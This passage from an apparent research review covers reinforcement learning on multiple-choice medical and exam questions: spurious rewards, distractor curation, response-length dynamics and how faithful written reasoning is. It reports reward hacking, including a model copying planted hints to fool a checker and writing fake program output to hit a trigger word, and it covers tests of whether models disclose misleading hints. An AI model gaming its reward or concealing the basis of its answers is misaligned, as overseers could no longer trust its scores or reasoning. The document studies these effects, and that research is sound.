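This condition separates guessing from elimination more sharply than the reward gap does. A guesser writes the same kind of reasoning whether the guess succeeds or fails, so training can't encourage the successes without encouraging the failures too. In symbols, $v_F = v_W$, and the left-hand side becomes $-(1-f)\lVert v_F - v_S\rVert^2$, which is negative. The flawed share therefore falls, however large it is at the start. (The exception is a question that the model sees often enough to memorise the letter. A flawed argument followed by that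 letter then becomes a reliable route of its own.)

An elimination routine that reliably ends on the right letter is already separate from the wrong responses, so they don't hold it back in this way. Moya and colleagues show that in the simplest case, where the model can freely adjust the probability of each group of responses, the ratio of flawed to sound rewarded responses grows whenever the flawed ones are more common. If 30% of responses reach the right letter soundly and 45% by elimination, training raises both the total reward and the share of responses that use elimination. Similarly, in Rad and colleagues' model, the rewarded kind of reasoning that starts out most common eventually replaces the others. Real networks share weights between kinds of response, so neither result holds exactly for them.

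Moya and colleagues also tried a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on a digit-replacement task where the checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose final digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong. At first, the model copied the hint as often as it answered correctly. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its responses on test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying presumably became more common because it was easier to reinforce than doing the task. The task was built to be exploitable, so the result demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it occurs in exam questions.

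Their analysis implies that anyone monitoring such a run cannot tell from the training record alone whether the accepted responses were sound, because the rewards would be the same either way. A rising reward on MedQA could come from better medical reasoning or from better elimination of wrong options. Telling these apart takes outside knowledge, which someone could supply by reading the reasoning, for instance. In the digit task, checking a quarter of the accepted responses and correcting the updates accordingly was enough to reach 95.2% correct.

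In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums with decimals and made the checker accept any response containing a chosen word or phrase. How far this shortcut spread depended on how common the phrase was at the start and on whether responses containing it tended to be correct anyway. When the checker accepted "Certainly", the model stopped improving early, at 64% accuracy compared with 86% for clean rewards. Accepting "python" led the model to write fake program output, and accuracy fell below 1% (all figures are from Gupta and Joshi's review). Rare phrases that went with wrong answers disappeared from the responses.

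Elimination probably resembles "Certainly" more than "python", because it is common, it often accompanies real knowledge, and a response still has to end on the right letter to earn a reward. The more likely danger is that learning plateaus. Once the model can answer a question by elimination every time, training on that question stops changing the model, whether or not it understands the question.

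Removing the options doesn't entirely stop models from reaching correct answers through wrong reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used Qwen3-32B to check the reasoning behind three other models' correct answers to open-ended mathematics problems, and found errors in 20% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30% while accuracy rose. Training should have reduced that share if these answers were lucky guesses, so the steady figure suggests that the model was using shortcuts that work reliably.

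Correct answers reached by flawed reasoning also helped early in training. When Ding and colleagues gave them the same negative reward as wrong answers, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better. Their final method gives 1 for a correct response with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct one with flawed reasoning and −1 for a wrong one. In a group of eight with one sound, one flawed and six wrong responses, the mean reward is −0.63, so the flawed response still gets a positive advantage. With five sound, one flawed and two wrong, the mean is +0.38 and the flawed response gets a negative advantage. The method therefore penalises flawed reasoning only when sound responses outnumber wrong ones. However, it needs a second model to judge the reasoning, and avoiding that is the main attraction of an answer key.

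### Changing the number of options

Guo and colleagues looked for a way to fix the problem by changing the questions rather than the reward. They first varied the number of options, using 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, 8,004 for training and 1,413 for testing. They made versions of each question with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 options, keeping the correct answer and choosing the wrong options at random. They then trained instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B separately on each version and tested every resulting model on all five.

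| Options in training | Tested on 2 | Tested on 4 | Tested on 6 | Tested on 8 | Tested on 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.3 / 77.6 | 67.8 / 64.2 | 60.5 / 56.3 | 54.3 / 49.5 | 52.4 / 46.7 |
| 4 | 80.0 / 72.2 | 70.0 / 65.2 | 63.8 / 58.2 | 57.4 / 51.9 | 56.2 / 48.6 |
| 6 | 79.6 / 71.2 | 69.6 / 64.4 | 64.1 / 57.5 | 59.2 / 52.7 | 57.9 / 49.7 |
| 8 | 76.8 / 67.7 | 69.7 / 61.6 | 63.9 / 56.3 | 60.9 / 52.1 | 58.2 / 48.4 |
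| 10 | 77.0 / 68.7 | 69.8 / 63.7 | 63.3 / 57.8 | 60.2 / 53.5 | 58.6 / 50.1 |

(Accuracy in %, Llama first and Qwen second.)

Models tend to do best on tests with the number of options they trained with. This holds on all five tests for Llama and on three for Qwen. It suggests that lucky guesses are not the main obstacle, since training on ten options should then give the best score on every test. Averaged over the five tests, Llama scores between 65.5% and 66.1% after training on anything from four to ten options, and 63.1% after training on two. Qwen's averages range from 57.2% to 59.2% with no clear trend.

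To compare tests of different difficulty, Guo and colleagues rescaled each score by the mean and spread of its column. The rescaled scores are highest when training and test questions have the same number of options. They fall as the numbers diverge, and fall faster when training had fewer options than the test. This asymmetry depends partly on the rescaling. In percentage points, Llama trained with two options and tested with ten scores 6.2 points below the model trained with ten, compared with a loss of 3.3 points in the reverse case. Qwen shows the opposite pattern, losing 3.4 points in the first case and 8.9 in the second. Most differences between neighbouring rows are too small to interpret, because a single score on 1,413 questions has a sampling error of about 1.3 points.

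Part of the mismatch comes from the option letters. Guo and colleagues rearranged the ten-option test so that each letter from A to J was correct equally often, then counted which letters the models chose. Both models chose A and B too often after training on two-option questions, but their choices were close to even after training on ten-option questions. A model that was never rewarded for answering "G" is apparently less likely to choose it, for reasons unrelated to its reasoning ability.

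The one larger model tested, Qwen2.5-14B, had the same problem. Training on two options improved its two-option score by 4.3 points and its ten-option score by only 0.3, while training on ten options improved them by 1.9 and 5.3 points respectively. For both smaller models, training on a mixture of all five versions worked nearly as well as training on the best single version (66.0% against 66.1% for Llama, 58.8% against 59.2% for Qwen), so mixing seems a reasonable default when the test format is unknown.

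If the number of options on the test is known, a trainer can add options to the training questions to match it. Guo and colleagues cut the training questions to two or four options, then had a language model write new wrong options to bring them back to ten. All the scores below are on the ten-option test.

| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 options | 52.44 | 46.66 |
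| 2 expanded to 10 by the model itself | 56.12 | 50.71 |
| 2 expanded to 10 by Qwen2.5-32B | 55.91 | 51.01 |
| 2 expanded to 10 by GPT-OSS-120B | 56.26 | 50.88 |
| 4 options | 56.19 | 48.57 |
| 4 expanded to 10 by the model itself | 56.72 | 50.60 |
| 4 expanded to 10 by Qwen2.5-32B | 56.63 | 50.59 |
| 4 expanded to 10 by GPT-OSS-120B | 56.44 | 51.00 |
| 10 original options | 58.61 | 50.07 |

New distractors from GPT-OSS-120B, which is far larger than the models being trained, worked about as well as those the models wrote themselves, so the benefit probably comes from the matching format and not from a stronger model's knowledge. Expansion fully restored Qwen's score. Llama recovered 3.7 of the 6.2 points it had lost when the questions started with two options, and hardly gained when they started with four, so the original distractors evidently had something that the generated ones lacked.

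Guo and colleagues found that the rate of spurious rewards fell from 0.241 with two options to 0.095 with ten. DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the reasoning in 400 pairs of responses, and people checked its verdicts. If all the spurious rewards had come from random guessing, the rate would have fallen to a fifth, about 0.048. If the amount of flawed reasoning, $\lambda$ and $s$ were the same in both conditions, the two rates would fit a model that guesses at random in about 37% of responses and finds the answer through a systematic preference in another 6%. Such preferences would then account for more than half of the spurious rewards with ten options. This calculation is rough because extra distractors should also lower $s$, but it suggests why the quality of the distractors might matter more than their number.

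### Changing how tempting the distractors are

To measure strength, Guo and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question from a reference model and looked at the wrong ones. The strength of a distractor is its share of those wrong answers:

$$\hat{s}_j = \frac{\text{number of times the model chose distractor } j}{\text{number of times the model chose any distractor}}.$$

If the model made no mistakes, every distractor gets a strength of zero. Suppose a model answers the urinary-infection question eight times and chooses nitrofurantoin four times, ciprofloxacin three times and ampicillin once. Ciprofloxacin then has a strength of 0.75, ampicillin 0.25, and the other distractors zero.

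They then cut the MMLU-Pro training questions to two options, the correct answer and one distractor, and varied which distractor they kept, so a random guess always had a 50% chance of being correct. They evaluated all the models on the ten-option test.

| Distractor kept in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest for the model itself | 49.36 | 39.87 |
| Random | 52.44 | 46.66 |
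| Strongest for the model itself | 53.22 | 46.98 |
| Strongest for the other of the two models | 52.25 | 46.94 |
| Strongest for DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.13 | 46.41 |

Weak distractors lowered Llama's score by 3.1 points and Qwen's by 6.8 compared with random ones. Choosing the strongest distractor raised the scores by only 0.8 and 0.3 points over a random choice, which is within sampling error. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that weak distractors hurt than that strong ones help. Part of the reason may be how strength was measured. With nine distractors and eight samples, the model always left at least one distractor unchosen, so the "weakest" always had a strength of zero.

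Guo and colleagues conclude that strong distractors make two-option training effective, but it still scored well below ordinary ten-option training, which reached 58.6% for Llama and 50.1% for Qwen on the same test. They also recommend choosing distractors based on the model's own mistakes. For Llama, this beat DeepSeek-V3.1's choices by 2.1 points, but for Qwen, all three reference models gave nearly the same result.

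The training curves fit the shortcut theory better than the final scores do. With weak distractors, the proportion of questions that the model answered correctly in every sampled attempt rose quickly, and the responses became shorter. With strong distractors or ten options, that proportion stayed lower. When a question has two options and one is absurd, every attempt soon earns the same reward, so the question stops changing the model. Random guessing can't produce this result, because guesses between two options are wrong half the time.

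### Building better distractors

*Iterative Distractor Curation* (IDC) is Guo and colleagues' method for strengthening the wrong options in an existing set of questions before training starts. It keeps the stem and the correct answer and works through the following steps for each question:

1. Have the model that is going to be trained answer the question several times, and compute the strength of each original distractor. Keep those with a strength above zero.
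2. If there are too few left, ask a generator model for enough new distractors to fill the gaps. Test the new set on the model and keep the newcomers that it chooses at least once.
3. If there are enough, ask for one new distractor and test it in place of the weakest. Keep it only if it proves stronger.
4. Discard any new distractor that a language model judges to mean the same as the correct answer.
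5. After seven rounds, choose the version with the most working distractors. Among equals, take the one the model answers correctly least often, and fill any remaining gaps with original distractors.

Qwen2.5-32B wrote the distractors in the main experiment, though the model being trained did about as well when it wrote its own. Preparing roughly 10,000 MedQA questions took about an hour and a half on eight GPUs, while the training that followed took 18 to 20 hours. Preparation is quick partly because the model only has to name a letter, without reasoning first. This is also a weakness, since a distractor that a model picks when answering immediately may be easy to reject after a few sentences of reasoning.

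After training on MedQA, Guo and colleagues tested the models on new MedQA questions and four other medical sets: the medical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, MedXpertQA, and PubMedQA, which consists of questions about biomedical research. They compared IDC with ordinary training and with three ways of dropping the options. The averages over the five tests were:

| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
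|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 39.39 | 48.63 |
| Original multiple-choice questions | 40.89 | 49.45 |
| Options removed from every question | 40.83 | 50.46 |
| Options removed, unsuitable questions left out | 40.89 | 50.91 |
| Rewritten by a model as short-answer questions | 40.36 | 50.49 |
| IDC | 42.62 | 51.90 |

The paper's headline gains of 3.2 points for Qwen and 3.3 for Llama are over the untrained models. IDC adds 1.7 points for Qwen and about 2.5 for Llama over ordinary training, and 1.7 for Qwen and 1.0 for Llama over the best of the three conversions. The largest single improvement over ordinary training is Llama's on MedQA, from 62.1% to 66.1%. The exception is Llama on PubMedQA, which Guo and colleagues treat as a short-answer test, where IDC scored 77.6%, slightly below the untrained model and all three conversions.

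It is unclear how stable the smaller gains are. Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three random seeds and report an advantage of 3.2 points for both models. But their scores for ordinary training in these runs average 39.33 and 48.59, almost exactly what the untrained models scored in the main experiment and well below the scores for ordinary training there. The repeated runs therefore don't clearly confirm the advantage over ordinary training. The IDC scores varied by only about a quarter of a point between seeds on average, which makes a chance result less likely.

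The gains from IDC were smaller on a larger model. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 53.9% on the medical tests with ordinary training and between 54.8% and 55.3% with IDC, depending on the generator. On law questions from MMLU-Pro, the same model scored 68.3% with ordinary training and 71.1% with IDC, averaged over three seeds. The law test had only about 100 questions, so the difference is fewer than three questions.

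IDC reduced the measured rate of spurious rewards on MedQA from 0.260 to 0.110, based on 200 pairs of responses. This supports the idea behind the method but doesn't prove that fewer spurious rewards caused the better scores. IDC also makes the questions harder, so more groups contain both right and wrong responses, which could improve training even if the reasoning behind the right answers were no better. The option-count experiment is another reason for caution, because going from two options to ten reduced spurious rewards by a similar amount but left Qwen's average score unchanged.

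The paper's worked example also raises doubts about the strength estimates. It follows a question about a man with a new heart murmur five days after a heart attack. The model at first answered this question correctly every time. After two filling rounds and two replacements, the question has three distractors labelled new and effective, but they are word for word the three it started with. Either the example contains a mistake, or eight quick answers are too few to tell a useless distractor from a working one.

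### Wrong options that turn out to be correct

A method that searches for increasingly tempting distractors will sometimes generate a correct answer. Guo and colleagues looked at 5,000 MedQA questions over seven rounds and found 652 generated distractors, in 222 questions (4.4%), that meant the same as the correct answer. Typical cases were "Vitamin B1" next to "Thiamine" and "Giant cell arteritis" next to "Temporal arteritis". The equivalence check caught these, and IDC replaced them.

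However, the check is narrow, because the judging model is instructed to object only if the two texts are completely identical in meaning. Suppose the generator proposed fosfomycin as a distractor for the urinary-infection question. It would pass because it is a different drug from nitrofurantoin, but doctors also use it for bladder infections in pregnancy. A model that reasoned well could therefore choose it and get no reward.

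In the earlier formula, such a distractor narrows the gap by lowering $\alpha$, the success rate of sound reasoning. Failing to reward sound reasoning is usually less dangerous than rewarding shortcuts. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, models whose correct answers the checker rejected because of their format or language learned more slowly but eventually reached similar accuracy. With such a distractor, though, a model can't avoid rejection by changing its format, because its answer is rejected for the knowledge it expresses.

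IDC's selection rule makes the problem worse. A second correct answer attracts responses that are then counted as mistakes, so it scores as a strong distractor and tends to survive later rounds. The 652 cases are only those the check recognised. Finding the others would take a medical expert, or at least a judge that assesses whether each distractor could be defended as an answer.

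## How response length and style change during training

The reward does not directly depend on how much the model writes, but length and style still change during training, sometimes several times in one run. Zhang and colleagues tracked these changes in their medical run, which used PPO to train the base model Qwen2.5-3B for ten passes over 10,178 MedQA questions. The training data included no examples of medical reasoning.

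### Six stages in one medical run

Zhang and colleagues divide the run into six stages:

1. At first the model ignored the format. Asked for the next step in treating a 27-year-old man in an emergency department, it wrote a short paragraph recommending supportive therapy and close monitoring. It used no tags, so it would have received the −1 for bad formatting whatever the paragraph contained.
2. It then learned the tags and became wordy. One question described a 61-year-old man who passed little urine two weeks after receiving a heart stent. The model restated his symptoms and test results, went through the options and chose cholesterol embolisation (C).
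3. The responses became more concise. A 65-year-old man with hypertension and asthma had acute chest pain, and the question asked which drug to add to aspirin. The model named his condition, recommended clopidogrel (C), and dismissed each of the other four drugs in a sentence saying that it was not the best choice for this patient.
4. The model started to give its answer at the beginning of the reasoning. It might open by stating that the correct answer was C and then explain why. The reasoning became much shorter.
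5. It moved the reasoning in front of the tags. For a woman with pain in the upper right abdomen, it discussed the options first, put only "Obstruction of the cystic duct" between the reasoning tags, and answered E. Responses grew longer again.
6. The reasoning moved back inside the tags in a shorter form. On the chest-pain question from stage 3, the model now named the condition, noted that clopidogrel is a common drug of the type needed, and answered C. It didn't discuss the other options. Some responses still gave the answer first.

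Zhang and colleagues describe stages 4 and 5 as reward hacking. The term fits loosely, because the model departed from the prompt's instructions in a way the reward didn't check, but a letter stated first earns no more than the same letter stated last. Zhang and colleagues had not seen answer-first responses reported for mathematics or code, and suggest that listing the options in the prompt makes them possible. With only a few options, some samples will name the right one immediately, and training reinforces those along with the other correct samples.

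They tried to penalise early answers, but the model used other wordings that still revealed the answer early. The larger Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly. They suspect that a more capable base model, or SFT before reinforcement learning, would reduce the problem.

The model also never started to check or correct its own work, although DeepSeek's models had done so in mathematics. Its reasoning stayed much shorter than is usual in mathematics or code. Zhang and colleagues think medical exam questions may require less reasoning.

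On 1,273 new MedQA questions, the finished model scored about the same as the SFT comparison model, which had learned only to output letters. It led only on the health questions from MMLU-Pro, by about 8 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the SFT model relied on shortcuts specific to MedQA, while the reasoning learned through reinforcement carried over. But only the finished model could write before answering, so some of the 8 points may come from reasoning during the test. The tie on MedQA suggests that written reasoning didn't help much on questions of the kind used in training.

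### Runs in which responses shrank

In *Clinical-R1*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had produced for half of the MedQA training questions (about 5,000). The resulting model wrote long, exhaustive responses. GRPO on the other half of the questions then made its responses much shorter.

Another reward, called CRPO, scores style as well as correctness. It gives 10 points for the right letter, 1 point for separating intuitive reasoning from analytical reasoning, 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis, and up to 0.5 for avoiding irrelevant text such as passages in another language. Responses with CRPO were longer than under GRPO but shorter than after SFT.

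Style accounts for at most 2 of the 12 points, but it has more influence than that share suggests. Advantages depend on differences within a group, so when all five sampled responses have the right letter, the 10 points each earns for it cancel out and style alone determines the update.

Two language models counted certain behaviours in the responses. The table gives the average number per response on MedQA. "Backtracking" means noticing an error and returning to an earlier step.

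| Training | Backtracking | Checking the answer | Unsupported claims | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 41.95% |
| GRPO | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.21 | 50.35% |
| CRPO | 1.18 | 1.30 | 1.06 | 52.41% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 2.34 | 1.72 | 0.81 | 51.07% |
| SFT, then CRPO | 3.29 | 2.02 | 0.76 | 53.07% |

GRPO alone improved accuracy by more than 8 points and hardly increased self-checking, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues saw. The model that had first imitated DeepSeek-R1 backtracked three times as often after GRPO, yet scored only 0.7 points higher. On MedXpertQA the two GRPO models tied at 12.64%. So the extra checking contributed little to the score, at least in the form that a 3-billion-parameter model had copied it. (The table has no row for SFT alone, so it doesn't show how much checking GRPO removed along with the length.)

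The rise in unsupported claims is more worrying. Their number grew by three quarters under plain GRPO while accuracy improved, and it also grew on the two other medical tests. Language models made these counts and doctors need to confirm them, but they suggest that a model's explanations can get worse while its score improves.

Length fell even further in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that accepts audio, on questions about recorded clips. With ordinary GRPO, the reward was 0.9 for the right answer and 0.1 for the format. Average response length held steady briefly, then fell to nearly zero by the end of the 400 training steps.

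The training questions almost certainly had answer options, although the description of the data, 40,176 questions from a collection called AVQA, doesn't mention any. The prompt for judging responses during training includes the correct letter and the letter given in each wrong response. In an example of how the grading criteria developed, the question is where a clip takes place, and the options are "aquatic", "at sea", "field" and "woods".

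Accuracy on the audio benchmark MMAU rose from 65.2% to 75.2% even though the reasoning disappeared from the model's responses. It also rose on two others, by 5.5 points on MMAR and 2.6 points on MMSU. In one test clip, a boy corrects his uncle's impression of a superhero, and the uncle mistakes this for praise. When asked why the uncle says his last sentence, the GRPO model wrote one line repeating the wrong option that he wants to explain he is imitating Superman.

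Yu and colleagues got longer responses by also rewarding the reasoning. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write criteria for a good explanation from each audio clip and to judge each response against them. When they added only this reward, length grew out of control. They then subtracted 0.15 for every 256 tokens of reasoning, which kept the length stable. Meeting one of the five criteria added about 0.1 on average, so an explanation that met one more criterion raised the total reward if it took fewer than about 170 tokens.

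The model trained this way scored 78.0% on MMAU and about 3 points more than plain GRPO on each of the three benchmarks. Plain GRPO had therefore produced a way of answering that was better than the original model's but not the best available. Extra text alone was not enough to improve on plain GRPO, since scores fell below it when a weaker model wrote and judged the criteria.

Responses also got shorter in several other runs. Weak distractors shortened them in Guo and colleagues' experiments, and Akter and colleagues report that training on many subjects reduced token use by 28%. AlphaMed is an exception, as it began to write step by step.

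### What the starting model already does

Reinforcement learning works on responses that the model produces, so it needs an existing behaviour to strengthen. Zhang and colleagues point out that their base model already reasoned in stage 1, and that its only failure was not using the tags.

The best test of how a model's starting point affects its later style comes from Gu and colleagues, who applied the same GRPO reward to two versions of one model. After training, the version that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 still backtracked and checked its work far more often than the other. A model's habits before reinforcement learning therefore seem to have a large effect on its style afterwards.

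A model's starting habits are less useful for predicting whether its responses will get longer or shorter. One base model's responses did both during the same medical run, while those of DeepSeek's much larger base model, trained mainly on mathematics and code, kept getting longer. The most obvious other possible explanation is that reasoning helps more on some questions than on others.

### When longer reasoning earns more reward

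Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) worked this idea out on a simple task in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*. The model has to give the product of a list of numbers, each 1 or −1. It first learns from a mixture of examples, some showing every intermediate product and the rest only the answer. With long lists, it soon learns to multiply step by step, but when it answers immediately, it is only guessing and is right half the time.

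Suppose a share $p$ of its responses use the long method. All of those earn a reward, but only half of the short ones do. If training then makes the model imitate its rewarded responses, the share of long responses in the next round is

$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The share of long responses rises from 25% to 40%, 57%, 73% and 84% over four rounds. The reward does not depend on length, and long responses become more common because they are correct more often.

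Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this for a simplified model and a method that trains only on rewarded responses. GRPO behaved the same way in their experiments. With lists of 50 numbers, response length grew from 1 to 50 while accuracy went from chance to 100%. They saw a similar rise when they trained Llama 3.2 3B on school word problems, after an SFT stage in which only 5% of the example solutions included reasoning.

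The change can look more sudden than it is because many evaluations use *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely next token. In the number task, greedy responses switch from short to long when $p$ passes one third, although the underlying share changes smoothly. Thresholds like this could explain some apparent stages in a training run.

The same reasoning applies to exam questions. If long responses are right with probability $a_L$ and short ones with probability $a_S$, each round multiplies the odds of a long response by the ratio of the two:

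$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a_L}{a_S}.$$

The ratio is 2 in the number task but only about 1.08 on a medical question where reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 65%. At the lower ratio, the share of long responses would take about 35 rounds to rise from 25% to 84%, instead of four. In this calculation, response length stays the same if reasoning doesn't affect accuracy and falls if reasoning lowers accuracy.

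Answer options tend to narrow the gap in success rate between reasoning and guessing. A short guess at an open-ended mathematics problem almost never succeeds, so reasoning has a large advantage. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, and quickly eliminating wrong options can do much better. This is probably the main reason to expect responses to lengthen less during training on multiple-choice questions than on open-ended mathematics.

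The medical runs fit this account fairly well. A model that couldn't reason before answering did as well on MedQA as the one that could, so writing more could earn little extra reward. In Clinical-R1, GRPO brought models with very different reasoning habits to nearly the same score.

The audio collapse would make sense if reasoning often led the model to wrong answers, since reasoning that is merely useless shouldn't disappear this way. Yu and colleagues note that extra reasoning on questions about what is audible makes the model more likely to invent things. A direct test would compare the accuracy of long and short responses to the same questions at the same point in training.

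This account explains Zhang and colleagues' six stages less well. The penalty for bad formatting explains the move from stage 1 to stage 2, but a fixed advantage for long or short responses would produce a steady drift, not repeated reversals. The account also doesn't explain why the reasoning moves outside the tags.

Responses can grow longer during training without the model learning to answer correctly. This could happen when Tsilivis and colleagues began reinforcement learning before the model had mastered the long method.

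### Whether the objective itself favours some lengths

Another possible cause is that GRPO divides each response's contribution to the training objective by the response's length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO, identified this as a source of bias and removed the division.

Suppose right responses have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Dividing by response length gives each token a weight of ±0.01 in a 100-token response and ±0.0025 in a 400-token response. Training therefore reinforces each token of a right response more strongly when the response is short, and discourages each token of a wrong response more weakly when the response is long. On this argument, right responses should become shorter and wrong ones longer.

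*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) objects that this explanation considers only the denominator. A longer response also adds terms to the sum, so its total weight stays the same. The paper reaches a similar prediction by looking at the token that ends the response. Training makes that token less likely when the answer is wrong, which encourages the model to keep writing, and more likely when the answer is right, which encourages it to stop at that point.

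The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Fatemi and colleagues also compare two right responses of different lengths and find that the shorter one usually gets the stronger push on its first token. That result depends on the division that the earlier paper criticised. The two sides still disagree about whether wrong responses would stop growing without it. The argument about the ending token doesn't depend on the division, which suggests that they would keep growing.

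However, that argument treats each response separately, while GRPO compares responses in groups whose advantages add up to zero. Without the division, right responses raise the probability of stopping with the same total weight as wrong ones lower it. Any overall change in length must come from differences between right and wrong responses.

A similar cancellation limits the effect of the division. Suppose a group has four right and four wrong responses, half of each kind are short and half long, and the first token determines whether a response will be short or long. Each short right response pushes the first token of short responses up by 0.01, and each short wrong one pushes it down by 0.01. The long responses cancel in the same way, so the group doesn't push the model's average length up or down.

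If three of the four short responses are right and only one of the four long ones is, training favours short responses with or without the division. In this simple case, the division affects the strength of the update, but the update's direction depends on which length is right more often, as in the account by Tsilivis and colleagues.

The division has a clearer effect later in a response. Once the reasoning has gone irreversibly wrong, a long continuation is penalised less per token than a quick ending, so rambling can persist. A quick ending is reinforced more than a long one if the answer is already settled and correct. An answer-first response settles its answer in the opening words, so this effect should apply to nearly the whole response.

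PPO has a related tendency, which matters because Zhang and colleagues used PPO. Fatemi and colleagues show that when $\lambda$ is below 1, the average advantage over a response of $T$ tokens is roughly

$$\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)},$$

where $R$ is the final reward minus what the value function predicted just before the end. This leaves out an error term from the value function's smaller fluctuations along the way. With the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$ and $R = 0.5$, a response of 100 tokens gets an average advantage of about 0.1, and one of 400 tokens about 0.025. Short right responses again receive more reinforcement per token. When $R$ is negative, long responses receive less discouragement.

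This may have contributed to stage 4 of the medical run, since naming the letter and adding a brief explanation is a quick way to finish a correct response. It can't explain the whole sequence, because the objective stayed the same throughout while length went up and down.

Fatemi and colleagues tested their account on very small sets of mathematics problems, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. When they trained it with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved, with a constant reward of −0.5, its responses grew longer. On competition problems that it solved between 16% and 37.5% of the time, its responses became shorter as accuracy rose, with both PPO and GRPO.

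If this pattern holds generally, multiple-choice training should usually shorten responses. With options to choose from, a model can answer almost every question correctly at least occasionally, so it rarely faces a long series of failures. Both runs in which GRPO shortened responses fit this prediction.

With GRPO, by contrast, responses on the four unsolvable problems collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. Every advantage was zero, which left only the KL penalty to drive training. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that short responses incur less of this penalty. The explanation is tentative, because a model that hasn't moved away from its starting point incurs no penalty at any length. They saw a related problem once the model solved every training question, which again left only the KL penalty.

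Yu and colleagues also used a KL penalty, with a small weight of 0.001, so it might have contributed to the audio collapse. It was probably not the main cause, since the model was still learning to answer better. It is also unclear whether length division mattered there or in Clinical-R1, because neither paper includes it in its published objective, but training software may apply it anyway. Repeating a run with and without each of these terms would separate the causes better than comparing papers that also differ in their models and data.

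### What the written reasoning says about the answer

A language model writes from left to right, so text that comes after a letter can't have helped to choose it. If a response opens by stating that the answer is C, the explanation that follows justifies C. The model could still give a different letter in the final answer block. Counting how often the final letter differs from the first would show whether the explanation ever changes the answer.

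The first letter wasn't necessarily a guess, because the network processes the whole question before it writes anything. It may be able to identify nitrofurantoin as suitable for a pregnant patient without spelling out the steps, as a doctor can. The audio model gained 10 points on MMAU while its written reasoning almost disappeared. But in the number task, a model that skipped the intermediate products stayed at chance accuracy. A short response is therefore more worrying when the question needs steps that the model can't carry out internally.

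A long response is not proof of reasoning either. In the stage 3 example, the model recommended beta-blockers for the man with chest pain, then rejected propranolol, which is a beta-blocker. The response never mentioned his asthma, the obvious reason to avoid propranolol, but it would still have earned the full reward for choosing clopidogrel.

Gu and colleagues give an example of the opposite mismatch, in which the reasoning was more informative than the chosen answer. The question was which risk factor was responsible for a lymphoma in a 77-year-old woman who had once received radiation for breast cancer. The model's reasoning included the radiation as a big risk factor, but its final answer was "previous breast cancer", which was wrong.

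The 1.5-billion-parameter model in Fatemi and colleagues' study used an average of 1,577 tokens for right answers and 3,431 for wrong ones on science and engineering questions from MMLU. These averages don't show that brevity improves accuracy, because difficult questions produce both longer responses and more mistakes.

Changing the length of one model's responses is better evidence. Fatemi and colleagues gave the same model further PPO training on just eight mathematics problems, then tested it on four benchmarks:

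| Benchmark | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU science and engineering, with options | 2,597 | 821 | 40.6% | 53.1% |
| MATH-500, no options | 4,842 | 1,965 | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 12,104 | 6,752 | 32.5% | 30.0% |
| AMC 2023, competition mathematics | 7,847 | 2,936 | 70.6% | 69.4% |

Much of the original text was evidently unnecessary to get the answer, though some of it may have helped on the three mathematics tests, where scores fell slightly. Some of the gain on MMLU may come from better formatting, because training also rewarded answers in the required form.

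### Deliberate pressure to be brief

Trainers often penalise length because long responses cost more to produce. This pressure might lead a model to leave out the considerations that determined its answer, but a test with misleading hints on multiple-choice questions gave mostly reassuring results.

The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on mathematics problems with the reward

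$$R = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)),$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which a response is longer than the average correct response in its group, and $\sigma$ converts this to a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct response one standard deviation longer than average earns about 0.71, and one that is equally far below the average earns about 0.89. Wrong responses earn nothing, so the model gains nothing by being brief and wrong.

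They then gave the models 5,000 MMLU questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. When a model switched to the hinted option, a judge model checked whether its reasoning gave the hint as a reason. Models disclosed the hint more often when training had shortened their responses more.

The cause of the increase in disclosure is unknown. One possible explanation is that the penalty only made the model choose the shorter kind of response it already produced, and that such responses disclose more, but this can't explain the whole increase. For the strongest penalty on Qwen3-4B, an estimated 59% of the increase remained after adjusting for length, and the experiment did not establish that length explains the other 41%.

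Earlier work on the same kind of penalty found less disclosure, and the difference seems to come largely from how disclosure is defined. The earlier test searched for words such as "professor", so it counted responses in which the model mentioned the hint but said it would reason independently, even if it then followed the hint. The stricter test counts only responses that present the hint as a reason for the answer.

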